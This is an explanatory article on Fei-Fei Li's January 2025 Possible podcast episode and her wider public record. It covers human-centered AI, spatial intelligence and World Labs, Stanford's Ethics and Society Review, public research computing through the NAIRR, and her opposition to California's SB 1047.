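# Fei-Fei Li on the Possible podcast: human-centered AI, government and doubts about AI doom

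## The episode, its speakers and what they discussed

In "Fei-Fei Li on spatial intelligence and human-centered AI", an episode of the podcast *Possible*, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li talks with the hosts Reid Hoffman and Aria Finger about artificial intelligence (AI), the principles that should guide it and its governance. Li calls her approach human-centered AI, meaning that people should build and govern AI to strengthen human beings and serve their welfare. She is also a prominent skeptic of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. She doubts that the term is useful, and she is wary of warnings that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

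According to the feed of Hoffman's *Possible* (2023), the episode came out on 15 January 2025, opened the podcast's fourth season and lasts 43 minutes and 13 seconds. The episode notes, Possible's *Fei-Fei Li on spatial intelligence and human-centered AI* (2025), list the topics and their starting times but do not quote Li. She explains her reasoning more fully in other interviews and posts, most of which came after the episode.

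### The guest and the hosts

Li studied physics at Princeton and earned a doctorate in electrical engineering from the California Institute of Technology in 2005. According to her biography on tim.blog, she directed Stanford University's AI laboratory from 2013 to 2018, was a vice president at Google and chief scientist for AI at its cloud business during a sabbatical in 2017 and 2018, and has advised the White House and the United Nations. She is a founding co-director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI), which opened in 2019. When she recorded the episode, she was also running World Labs, a startup she had co-founded to build AI that works in three dimensions.

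Hoffman co-founded the professional network LinkedIn. According to Marketplace's *Superagency explores how AI can enhance human potential to new heights* (2025), he was a founding investor in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and sat on its board before moving on to ventures such as the chatbot developer Inflection AI. He published the book *Superagency* in the same month as Li's episode. Its subtitle is about what could possibly go right with AI, which Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*, took as a sign of his optimism. Hoffman uses "superagency" to mean the rise in people's power to act when a technology gives millions of them new abilities at once. Li uses similar language in the episode, where respect for human agency is one of the principles she discusses.

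The two also know each other well. Hoffman introduced Li as "my friend" in an earlier public conversation, which the venture capital firm Greylock published as *Human-Centered AI*. In 2021 he said he chaired Stanford HAI's advisory board. The notes to another episode of Possible list Li, along with the technology executives Mustafa Suleyman and Kevin Scott, among the people who have helped Hoffman keep the human outcomes of technology in mind. Later in 2025 he interviewed her again, for Masters of Scale's *How to be ‘fearless’ in the AI age*.

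Finger, a former chief executive of the youth nonprofit DoSomething.org, co-hosts the guest episodes and interviews Hoffman about his own views in between. According to its description, the podcast aims to sketch the brightest version of the future and explore what would happen if everything "breaks humanity's way". Hoffman is a friend and institutional ally of Li's and has money in the industry. None of this counts against her arguments, but it made the podcast a poor place to test them.

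### The conversation in order

The feed divides the episode into chapters. Each length below is the time from the start of one chapter to the start of the next, leaving out the opening two minutes and a nine-second advertising break.

| Starts at | Topic | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1:55 | Greetings and introductions | 1:48 |
| 3:43 | ImageNet, and how data and models depend on each other | 2:23 |
| 6:06 | World Labs and spatial intelligence | 3:57 |
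| 10:03 | Boundaries between physical and digital 3D worlds | 1:47 |
| 11:50 | Large language models and large world models | 1:12 |
| 13:02 | What people can create with technology | 1:02 |
| 14:04 | Principles for AI: human agency and respect | 3:12 |
| 17:16 | Stanford HAI | 1:57 |
| 19:13 | What this moment in AI means for humanity | 1:53 |
| 21:06 | Cooperation across sectors | 4:04 |
| 25:10 | AI4ALL and diversity in AI development | 1:50 |
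| 27:09 | AI in healthcare | 3:11 |
| 30:20 | The founding of AI and the meaning of "AGI" | 2:40 |
| 33:00 | AI agents and voice | 1:42 |
| 34:42 | Li's mentor and his advice | 2:36 |
| 37:18 | Rapid-fire questions | 5:55 |

Li's technical work takes up the most time, a little over nine minutes from ImageNet to the comparison of model types. Human-centered AI is next at about seven minutes, counting the chapters on principles, Stanford HAI and the present moment. Cooperation between universities, companies and government takes four minutes. Then come AI4ALL, a nonprofit Li co-founded to bring AI education to young people from underrepresented groups, and medicine, one of the fields in which she expects AI to do the most good. AGI and the early history of the field together take less than three minutes.

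The episode description also mentions "regulatory guardrails" and governance, although neither term appears in a chapter title. That discussion is most likely in the chapter on cooperation across sectors.

Neither the chapter titles nor the episode description mentions extinction, loss of control or doom. The speakers may have mentioned these in passing, but the chapter list shows that the producers didn't consider them a main topic. The podcast did discuss the subject two episodes later, when Hoffman and his co-author talked about *Superagency* and spent more than five minutes sorting people into "Doomers, Gloomers, Zoomers, and Bloomers". Li's skepticism about AI doom appears more in her wider public record than in this 43-minute episode.

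### ImageNet

Li is known in the field mainly for ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs that people labeled with what each one shows. She began the project in the mid-2000s because she thought computer vision lacked enough data. Most researchers in the field were then trying to design better algorithms, which they tested on small sets of pictures.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It receives a picture and guesses the label. A training procedure compares the guess with the human label and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, then repeats this for picture after picture. With a few thousand examples, a large network can memorize them and then fail on new photographs. With more than a million, showing dogs in many poses and kinds of light, memorizing works less well than learning the features that dogs share.

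ImageNet also gave researchers a public contest in which every entry was scored the same way on the same pictures. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, a type that scans an image for small local patterns and combines them into larger ones. Given five guesses per picture, their best entry missed the right label on about 15% of the test pictures, compared with about 26% for the next-best team. In a June 2025 talk, summarized in the notes to Y Combinator's *Fei-Fei Li* (2025), Li recalled her shock at the convolutional networks' performance. Within a few years deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, had become the dominant approach in computer vision and then in most of AI.

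ImageNet supplied the data that convolutional networks, which dated from the 1980s, had lacked. The Toronto team also relied on graphics processors fast enough to train a large network. The episode's chapter title, on the interplay between data and models, fits this history better than popular accounts do, since they tend to give the dataset nearly all the credit. Lenny's Newsletter, for example, calls it the dataset that "sparked the deep-learning revolution".

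The experience also helps explain Li's later research. She had seen a field stall because it lacked the right kind of data, and she now says language-based AI has a similar problem.

### Why Li thinks language is not enough

A large language model (LLM) learns mainly from text. Developers cut the text into short pieces and train the model to predict the next piece from the ones before it. This method led to ChatGPT. Li's alternative is the large world model (LWM), which is meant to represent and generate three-dimensional environments, much as an LLM does with text. It is intended to give machines spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive, reason about and act in three-dimensional space.

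Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, attributes the difference to the training data. World models learn from video and other material that depicts the physical world, so that they can capture how things move, such as how a ball bounces. In a post that Oreskovic quotes, Li stated the founding belief of World Labs: "The universe isn't made up of words, it's made of real things."

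One reason she has given for this belief comes from evolution. A profile of Li that accompanies TKEthics Pulse's *Fei-fei Li shares her view on spatial intelligence* (2025) reports that at a conference in June 2026 she described the large world model as rooted in the evolution of animal intelligence, which began with seeing and moving. Language arrived very late in that history. Another reason concerns action. A robot that clears a table needs information about where the cup is, what is behind it and what will happen when the robot pushes it, and a written description of the table provides very little of this information.

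A photograph flattens a scene, so countless different arrangements of objects could produce the same photograph. A system that generates only flat images can therefore produce a convincing view of a room and then an inconsistent one when the camera turns, because it doesn't have to keep track of the far side of the sofa. Li told O'Reilly that the pixels AI now generates are beautiful, but her company builds models that operate in 3D space and represent geometry and orientation. The same kind of representation can serve a robot in a real kitchen and a player in an imaginary one, which is presumably why the episode moves straight from spatial intelligence to the boundary between physical and digital worlds.

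Li sees spatial intelligence as part of the human-centered program as well as a technical bet. Stanford HAI's *Fei-Fei Li says understanding how the world works is the next step* presents it as a way to enable human-centered uses in robotics, healthcare and education.

The arguments support well the claim that text is a limited source of knowledge about space and that machines which handle physical objects need something richer. They give much weaker support to the claim that intelligence in general must be built on seeing and moving. The evolutionary argument describes how intelligence developed in animals, but language models became capable writers and programmers in a different way. Language models and world models are also less distinct than they were, since the leading language models now accept images and people can steer world models with words.

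World models also have gaps. In June 2025 Li called spatial intelligence a fundamental and still-missing piece of AI, according to the introduction to *Fei-Fei Li* (Li, Casado and Torenberg, 2025). Six months later, when her company had a product on the market, world models still lacked physics, according to the notes to *What Comes After ChatGPT* (Li, Johnson and colleagues, 2025). A model can get the shape of a glass right without representing that the glass will break. Li was also selling the technology she was recommending, although her interest in vision predates the company by about two decades.

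### World Labs since the episode

When Li spoke to Hoffman and Finger, World Labs was still at an early stage. Its best-known product, Marble, came out late in 2025 and turns text or images into 3D worlds that users can explore. In July 2026 the company bought SceniX, a startup co-founded by Yunzhu Li, an assistant professor at Columbia University. Li, Li and Casado (2026) explain in *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* that the purchase was made to train robots in simulation. Developers of language models could start from an enormous stock of existing writing, but no comparable stock of robot movements exists, and collecting one with real machines is slow. The alternative is to copy a real setting into a simulator, let the robot practice there and transfer the skill back.

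gen-ai.news' *AMD Acquires World Labs for $8.2 Billion, Bringing Fei-Fei Li Onboard* (2026) also describes a model called Atlas, which generates and simulates 3D environments from minimal input.

By then the chipmaker AMD had agreed, on 28 September 2026, to acquire World Labs for $8.2 billion in stock. AMD makes graphics processors, the chips used to train and run most large AI models, and competes in that market with the much larger Nvidia. AMD and World Labs had been working together since 2025 to run World Labs' models efficiently on AMD's chips, and Li called AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, a great friend and an early investor. Oreskovic reported that Li justified the sale on technical grounds, saying that without dedicated work on hardware, AI would stay inefficient, hard to scale and "trapped in the digital world".

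AMD announced on 16 November 2026, seven weeks after the agreement, that the deal had closed, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). Li is now AMD's chief scientist and an executive vice president, and reports directly to Su. Her researchers will continue their work on foundation models. AMD wants what they learn to shape its future hardware, software and systems, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026).

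When she spoke in January 2025, Li was a professor and the head of a young company that had to obtain computing power. Since the sale, she has helped lead a company that sells it, which gives her a commercial interest in any policy that increases spending on AI hardware. She argued for giving universities more computing power before she had that interest, but it is relevant to her future statements on the subject.

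## What Li means by human-centered AI

Possible gives one chapter of the episode to human agency and respect as principles for AI. Li laid out the reasoning behind them in her 2021 conversation with Hoffman, published by Greylock. It has four steps:

1. People make AI, as they have made every earlier tool.
2. The values in an AI system therefore come from people. In Li's words, "there are no independent machine values."
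3. People are therefore responsible for how they build AI, how they use it and what limits they put on it.
4. They should use it to strengthen what human beings can do, and not to replace them.

The second step is true only if "values" covers more than what the makers intended. A hiring system trained on past applicants for computing jobs, few of whom were women, may rank women lower even if nobody who built it wanted that. Li used this example and said that developers can't blame the data and have to correct for it in the algorithm. She didn't address whether a system could come to act against its makers' intentions, which is central to the dispute over AI catastrophe.

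Li's argument rules out blaming the machine, but its third step leaves open which people are responsible. She said bias can enter when people define the problem, collect the data, design the algorithm or deliver the service. Different organizations often do these things.

### Human agency

In Fast Company's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says you can enjoy AI’s benefits*, an interview about her memoir *The Worlds I See*, Li said that human beings are defined by will, emotion, agency and relationships rather than by memory or computing power. She said her greatest fear was the loss of agency, people's power to decide and act for themselves. She thought talk of machine overlords was overhyped, but worried that a poorly educated public could make it a self-fulfilling prophecy.

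Li advised a writer worried about ChatGPT to have it draft a piece, correct the draft and show people how much had changed. She guessed it would be 95%. She also compared language models to a "glorified calculator" and doubted that anyone could switch one on, leave the room and come back to a finished product.

The memoir came out in 2023, and AI agents now finish long pieces of work in just that way, so her case for agency is weaker wherever it relies on the limits of the tools. But it also rests on the moral claim that people should make the important decisions even when a machine could make them competently. Li made this argument to Masters of Scale in 2025, saying that trust "cannot be outsourced to machines" and that people must keep the agency to build it as machines become better at reasoning and acting. Hoffman replied that her work on human-centered AI had helped lead him to focus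 on agency.

The moral version of human-centered AI is the better one, but it doesn't specify how much people should delegate. For example, someone can freely choose to let an AI agent manage their savings, but they will then make fewer choices about money.

### Individuals, communities and society

In May 2025 Li described human-centeredness as three concentric circles, according to Delphina's *How Human-Centered AI Actually Gets Built* (2025). The innermost circle is the individual, whose dignity, privacy and agency a system should respect. The middle circle is the community. Her example was artists and other creators, whom AI should help without taking what is rightfully theirs. The outermost circle is society, where she placed jobs, government, geopolitics and the question of whether everyone shares in the gains from higher productivity.

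The circles work well as a checklist, because a product can help its user and still harm people in the outer circles, but they don't rank the interests they list. For example, an image generator lets millions of people who can't draw make pictures, but illustrators may lose commissions to it. Li raised the relationship between AI and creators as something to work out, and gave no rule for cases where helping one group harms another.

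If the values in AI come from its makers, as Li argues, it matters who those makers are. Li told Hoffman that she and her former student Olga Russakovsky started from the question of who makes AI around 2014, when deep learning was taking off and the field had few women or people of color. AI4ALL, the nonprofit they founded, teaches high school students about AI in summer programs and mentors them through college and their early careers. By 2021 it had about 20 chapters.

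As an example of what a narrow base can do, Li cited researchers' finding that most of the American medical data used in AI research came from California, Massachusetts and New York. Someone from another state might notice the gap sooner. But a more diverse team still has to work with the data and budget it is given, and students need years to reach jobs where they have a say. AI4ALL is a reasonable long-term effort, but it gives today's developers no procedure to follow.

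### The Ethics and Society Review

Stanford HAI does research, teaches students and briefs policymakers, and it has lobbied for public computing power. It also funds other people's research, which allowed it to turn the principle into a procedure. American universities already have institutional review boards, which protect study participants. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, so they decline to review much AI research.

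The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is meant to fill the gap. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers attach a statement to their grant application. It covers risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. It also says what principles anyone in the field should follow to reduce those risks, and how the project's own design applies them.
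2. The funder judges the applications on their merits and sends the review panel only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They comment on it and rate their concern from 1 to 5.
4. If the concerns are serious, the researchers must respond, and may have to change their plans more than once.
5. The panel makes its recommendation, and only then does the funder release the money. The funder keeps the final decision.

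HAI was the funder in the pilot, according to Stanford Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, and the first panel included anthropologists, computer scientists, historians, philosophers and medical faculty. The organizers began requiring applicants to explain how the design reduces each risk after early applicants named risks and then argued that they were unlikely.

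Bernstein and colleagues also evaluated the first year:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 41 (6 large grants, 35 small) |
| Proposals whose researchers had to respond to the panel | All 6 large, 10 of the 35 small |
| Small proposals in which the panel found an issue the researchers had not raised | 26 of 35 |
| Survey responses saying the review influenced the project's design | 58% |
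| Survey respondents willing to go through it again | 100% |
| Interviewees who could name a specific change to their project | 4 of 16 |

The strongest evidence is the 26 of 35 figure, which shows that outsiders with different training regularly saw problems that the researchers had missed or left out. The 58% figure is weaker evidence because researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered the survey, they answered it after the review, and there was no comparison group. A few had applied partly because the program included an ethics review. One interviewee did make a large change, making privacy the main research question of a project on buildings. Nobody measured whether the finished projects did less harm than they would have done without the review.

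The panel eventually supported all 41 projects. The review's stated goal is to help researchers improve their projects rather than block them, so this isn't damning, although Bernstein and colleagues admit that panelists tended to act as reviewers instead of coaches. Some of the researchers' concessions were small. One team planned to measure stress at work with sensors, which an oppressive employer could use to watch staff. When the panel asked for specific safeguards, the researchers explained how they would protect the data but not what would happen once a company sold the technology. In the end, the panel accepted their promise to explain the privacy features, and why those features matter, in all their papers.

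Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the review had grown to cover more than 160 proposals and over $67 million in research funds. Bias was a risk in 80% of the HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. These figures cover only research that academics planned to do with HAI's money, and companies that don't need the money don't have to go through the panel's review.

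### Sensors that watch for falls

Li's own example of the review in practice came from healthcare. Her mother has a heart condition, and in decades of accompanying her to hospitals, Li noticed how little doctors and nurses know about what a patient is doing when nobody is in the room. With the physician Arnold Milstein, she started a Stanford program to fill that gap with sensors and AI. One of its projects was for frail residents of homes for older adults. Falls among older Americans cause pain and death, and they cost the health system more than $40 billion, according to the figure Li gave Hoffman in 2021.

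The system uses computer vision. A sensor monitors the room, and software trained to recognize human behavior checks for signs that a resident is in danger of falling, so that staff can help. With edge computing, some of the processing can happen on a device near the sensor, so not everything has to be sent to a distant data center.

Li said that she and her colleagues began with the technical problem and had not thought through several others. One was privacy, since a sensor that can detect a fall can also record a person undressing. Another was whether a recording of a caregiver abusing a resident could serve as evidence in court. The team also had not considered how to explain the system to an adult son or daughter deciding whether a parent should have it. Bioethicists, legal scholars and philosophers on the ESR panel guided the researchers through these questions.

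Li said the privacy concern pushed the team toward secure computing, newer encryption and federated learning. In federated learning, each site trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends back only the resulting adjustments to the model's numbers, so the recordings stay at the site. Li concluded that guardrails often advance technology, although many people fear that they slow it down.

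That conclusion is fair for privacy from outsiders, because these techniques make it harder for a company or a hacker to collect video from many homes. They do less for a resident who doesn't want to be watched at all, and they don't resolve the question about abuse. They may even make that question harder to resolve, because deleting recordings quickly protects privacy but also destroys evidence. Li didn't say how the team resolved this.

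Li's account also raises the question of whose agency counts, since the adult child weighs up the system but the sensor monitors the parent. A parent might prefer some risk of falling to constant observation. Li recognizes the conflict, and told Delphina that even well-intentioned healthcare sensors can intrude on privacy or take away a person's agency. Her principle gives the team a reason to ask the parent, but it doesn't settle what to do if the parent refuses and the family insists. The account of the benefits also comes from Li, who was co-director of the institute that required the review.

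### Jobs and the word "replace"

Li's view of work also comes largely from hospitals. She told Hoffman that a nurse performs more than 200 tasks in an average shift and spends two hours on records. If AI took over some of this work, nurses would have more time for patients. She said that no machine could replace the human care at the center of the job. She expected AI to replace or assist with tasks, not necessarily whole jobs, because almost every job combines many kinds of task. But she thought machines should replace people in dangerous work, such as deep-water exploration.

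iFeng's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026), a Chinese version of an interview with Dawn Nakagawa of the Berggruen Institute, reports that Li feels uncomfortable when people connect the word "replace" with AI, and wants them to think of AI as enhancing people. Her reason is that AI is a means to a good society in which everyone can grow and prosper, or at least that is what she hopes it will be.

Such a hope can guide a designer, but it isn't a forecast about employment. The argument about tasks doesn't rule out job losses either. If software does a third of an office's work, the employer can give everyone more time for the rest or employ fewer people. Hoffman conceded in the 2021 conversation that some jobs might become so efficient that fewer people would do them.

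Some of the best-known evidence comes from the lab of the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, which Li helped bring to HAI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied the payroll records of millions of American workers. Since late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. The losses were mainly in work that AI tends to automate rather than work where it mostly assists people. Payroll records can't prove that AI was the cause, but the pattern supports Li's view that the difference between assisting and replacing matters. It is also a reason to keep the word "replace", since people need a name for what may be happening to those young workers.

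Li acknowledges that workers can lose out. According to Huxiu's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), she said in another interview that year that rapid productivity growth doesn't automatically spread wealth and opportunity, and that she was most pained to see teachers left behind by the technology.

The ESR reviewed one such case, in which a team that wanted to build AI tutors said its tools would multiply what teachers could do. The panel asked what would make the system more useful for that than for replacing teachers. The researchers committed to designing it on the assumption that a teacher is in the room with the student. A school could still buy the tutor and cut staff, but others could now check the team's promise. The scholars who run the review made the same point about medicine in their 2024 submission. They wrote that if a team building a decision aid for doctors offered only the principle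 of "augmenting, not replacing" them, panelists might find this insufficient and ask how the design would carry it out.

### Military AI

In 2018, when Li was chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, Google had a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage. *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles* (Gioino, 2026) describes internal emails, obtained by *The New York Times*, in which Li backed the deal but urged colleagues to avoid "any mention or implication of AI" in announcing it, because weaponized AI was such a sensitive topic. She told the newspaper that it was deeply against her principles to work on any project she thought was meant to weaponize AI. Google decided not to renew the contract.

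In November 2026 *Fortune* published remarks Li had made to the writer Walter Isaacson. She said it was "hardly pragmatic and realistic" to imagine that the tools people build would stay out of defense. Her main reason was that people have fought with stones, knives, fire, gunpowder and airplanes, and she believes they will use AI too. She also gave a moral reason, that societies sometimes need such tools to defend peace and sometimes need to control them so that they don't hurt people unnecessarily. When Isaacson asked whether the greater danger was military use of AI or technologists' refusal to work on national security, she said there was no single answer.

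Gioino calls this a shift. The tone has changed, but the two statements are compatible, because the earlier one was about what Li herself would work on and the later one is mostly a prediction. Someone can expect wars to continue and still refuse to design weapons. In the remarks *Fortune* published, Li does not say whether she would still refuse. The question is more pressing now that she is chief scientist of a company whose processors hospitals or armies could use.

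Even in 2018, Li's principle of human-centered AI couldn't settle the argument among Google's employees over whether software that finds objects in drone footage counts as weaponizing AI. The software doesn't fire anything, but it can help someone choose a target. A supporter of Maven could point to the soldiers and civilians that better information might save, and an opponent to the people a strike might kill. To choose between them, Li would need a more specific rule, such as which decisions a human must always make or which uses a supplier should refuse.

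## Public research capacity and the regulation of AI

Li wants government to pay for AI research at universities, because computing power, data and talent are moving into companies. She also wants government to regulate what people do with AI while leaving research as free as possible. She explained both positions on the PBS interview program *Firing Line*, four months after the episode.

### Why Li wants public money for AI research

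Li told *Firing Line* that American innovation works like a relay race, in which universities and the public sector do basic research and companies then turn the results into products. She worries that universities can no longer do their part, because they have few of the chips and little of the data, and many of their best people leave for industry.

The history of her field supports her on computing power. In 2012 the Toronto team took less than a week to train its winning ImageNet network on two gaming graphics cards, which almost any university lab could have afforded. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 language model on more than 16,000 specialized processors, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to buy.

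Li's view had changed little by June 2026, when she told *Scientific American* that the United States still had the healthiest research system in the world. She welcomed private investment but said the concentration of resources in companies was "not sustainable in the long term". She also said federal investment in science had not grown for many years. She thought that, with immigration restricted, the country also needed to train more of its own scientists, starting in its schools.

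Li argues on economic grounds that basic research produces public goods, such as new knowledge and trained people, which benefit many more people than those who paid for them. Companies therefore tend to fund too little of it. The argument is convincing for her example of colleagues who study how whales communicate, but less so for the design of language models, where companies have spent enormous sums without any subsidy. Public research capacity also matters for oversight, because companies have little reason to pay outsiders to look for faults in their products.

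### From a research cloud to the NAIRR

In 2020 Li and John Etchemendy, the other founding co-director of Stanford HAI, called for a national research cloud that would give academics computing power and government data their universities couldn't provide. According to the Greylock transcript, Hoffman credited HAI's campaign with the law that created a federal task force in January 2021. Li became one of the 12 members of the task force, whose job was to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a program to give researchers outside large companies access to computing power and data.

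The task force published its plan in January 2023. It asked for $2.6 billion over six years, mostly for computing and data, including an estimated $55 million to $65 million a year to manage the program. Congress didn't fund the plan. President Joe Biden instead ordered a pilot, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened in January 2024 with resources from other agencies and from companies. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order five days after Li's episode came out, but NSF kept the pilot running.

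By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects and thousands of students and other users, according to NSF. It was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is now making it a permanent part of the agency, as Kelley (2026) reports in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. A new operations center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, will train users, coordinate the organizations that supply the computing, and run the website where researchers find resources. The award is $35 million over five years, according to UC San Diego's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*. That is $7 million a year, about an eighth of the lowest figure the task force gave for managing the program.

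The center depends on this award, which a future administration could decline to renew. The CREATE AI Act, which members of Congress introduced in 2023 and again in 2025, would write the NAIRR into law and so give it a firmer basis. The name has also changed, and *Building the Future of AI Accessibility* (Hoke, 2026) expands the initials as "National Architecture for Innovation, Research, and Resource-sharing".

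NSF also started a $100 million program for regional computing hubs in August 2026, with ten hubs at first, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026). A month earlier, it had announced $83 million for research data systems. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports a much larger federal commitment, but also that total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. Li asked for more support for basic science in general as well as for AI, so this meets only half of her request.

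### How the public effort compares with company spending

Nvidia, a NAIRR partner, gives researchers on the projects it supports at least four of its DGX machines for at least a month, according to TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026). A DGX machine typically holds eight processors, so the minimum is 32 processors for a month, or about 23,000 processor-hours. Meta reported using 30.8 million processor-hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model. A team with the minimum allocation would need more than a century to match that, assuming similar chips.

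The funding gap is just as wide. In the month of Li's episode, Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in one fiscal year, roughly 30 times the task force's six-year budget. Nvidia plans to put $1 billion into American science over five years, according to *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* (Lilly, 2026). The NAIRR operations center gets less than 4% of that over the same length of time.

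Most scientists don't need to train a frontier model, though. The pilot's projects include predicting protein structures, tracking disease outbreaks and developing energy materials. A few dozen processors can be enough to train a specialized model or adapt one that a company has released. The NAIRR therefore supports science and teaching reasonably well, but it is far too small to let universities build systems that compete with the companies' best.

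It also leaves universities dependent on companies. The pilot has more than 25 private-sector partners, and a researcher who wants to expose flaws in a partner's product may be relying on that partner's machines. Universities can reduce this dependence by pooling their own resources. In October 2026 the White House announced a consortium of 15 universities in 10 states that will build and share large computing facilities. *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium* (Gregory, 2026) reports that the members had already invested a combined $1 billion.

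### Regulating uses and regulating models

On *Firing Line*, Li said that government should encourage "upstream" research and add guardrails as the technology gets closer to consumers and small businesses. Her first example was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose rules she wants updated for AI in food and medicine. Her second was the country's response to car deaths, which was to introduce seat belts and speed limits rather than shut down Ford or General Motors.

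A rule about uses applies to a product with a particular purpose, such as software that looks for tumors in chest scans. The regulator can ask which patients the software is for, how many tumors it misses and how many healthy people get needless tests because of it. The same underlying model might also sort vacation photos, which needs no such review. Regulating the use works better here because the danger depends on the setting. The company selling the software can measure its errors in patients, while the model's developer can't test every product that someone might build with it.

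A rule about models applies to the developer of a general-purpose system, whatever customers later do with it. It might require the developer to test for dangerous abilities, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Such a rule works better when the user would never ask for approval. For example, someone who wants an AI model's help to make a biological weapon is already breaking the law and will not apply for a license, but the developer can test the model for that ability before release and try to block it. The developer can't take back the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) once it has published them.

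Li's examples don't fit her rule very well. A speed limit governs how people use cars, but a seat belt requirement governs how manufacturers build them. The FDA also regulates part of drug development, since a company generally needs its clearance before testing a new drug on people. Both examples support government intervention before a product reaches consumers, but they don't establish which risks from an AI model are serious enough to justify it.

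### Li's case against SB 1047

California's legislature took up that question in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and required their developers to run safety tests and limit the risks they found, according to Fortune (2024). The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm", Fortune reported that July. Critical harm meant disasters such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage.

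Li criticized the bill in an August op-ed, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* (2024). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, answered her in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*. They disagreed on four points.

Li objected that the bill would hold a model's original developer responsible when someone else misused it, although no developer can predict every use. Marcus replied that the bill covered only a short list of extreme harms and required reasonable safeguards, not perfect foresight. He was right about the bill's scope, but Li's objection had some merit for open models. Under the bill as passed, responsibility moved to whoever modified a model only if they spent more than $10 million doing so. If someone removed the safeguards for less than that, the original developer could still have to show that it had taken reasonable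 care.

Li's argument against the shutdown requirement was weak. She wrote that a mandatory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development because programmers wouldn't build on software that someone might delete. But Marcus pointed out that the requirement didn't cover open models that had left the developer's control. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also notes amendments that limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer".

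Li predicted a "death knell" for academic AI, but she acknowledged that academic models fell below the bill's threshold. She feared that they would cross it if universities got the funding she wanted. That was unlikely, because the bill also covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had used less than 40% of that. Her better argument was that companies might release fewer models for students and academics to study. Nobody can check that prediction, because the bill never took effect.

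Li complained that SB 1047 did nothing about bias or deepfakes. But a state can address those harms in other laws, so leaving them out isn't a reason to reject a bill about disasters. In September 2024, for example, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes. Marcus replied that Li had offered no alternative for dealing with disasters. In her op-ed, she offered to work with Wiener on a better law but didn't say what should be in it.

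Li also didn't mention in her op-ed that SB 1047 would have started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cloud for researchers and others, which should have appealed to her. She also left out her company, World Labs, which had raised $230 million by the time of the veto. Andreessen Horowitz, one of its investors, campaigned against the bill. Li's concern for universities was much older than World Labs, but she should have told readers about the company.

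Others shared her concerns. Eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill, Fortune reported. The legal scholar Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that compliance would be much harder for startups than for Google, and that the changes made for open-source developers still left them with a significant burden.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported the bill in Fortune, writing that it would encourage research on AI safety and so help innovation in the long term. Li had made a similar argument in 2021, when she told Hoffman that privacy concerns had pushed her team toward better technology. She didn't explain in her op-ed why guardrails would have the opposite effect in this case.

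### The California working group

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wanted a future bill to focus on AI in high-risk settings, a position close to Li's, and asked Li and other experts to advise on guardrails. She led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

In February 2025, while the group was working, Li said that policy should rest on "science, not science fiction". According to Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on ‘science’* (2025), she meant that policymakers should deal with AI as it is now, not visions of utopia or apocalypse. But in its draft, published the following month, the group said that AI policy should also consider risks nobody has yet observed.

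The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), explains why. Evidence about a risk can come from experiments, simulations and the history of other technologies as well as from past accidents. People could reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without seeing one explode. The report says that if the most extreme predictions about AI are correct, doing nothing now would have extremely severe consequences, though it doesn't claim that they are correct.

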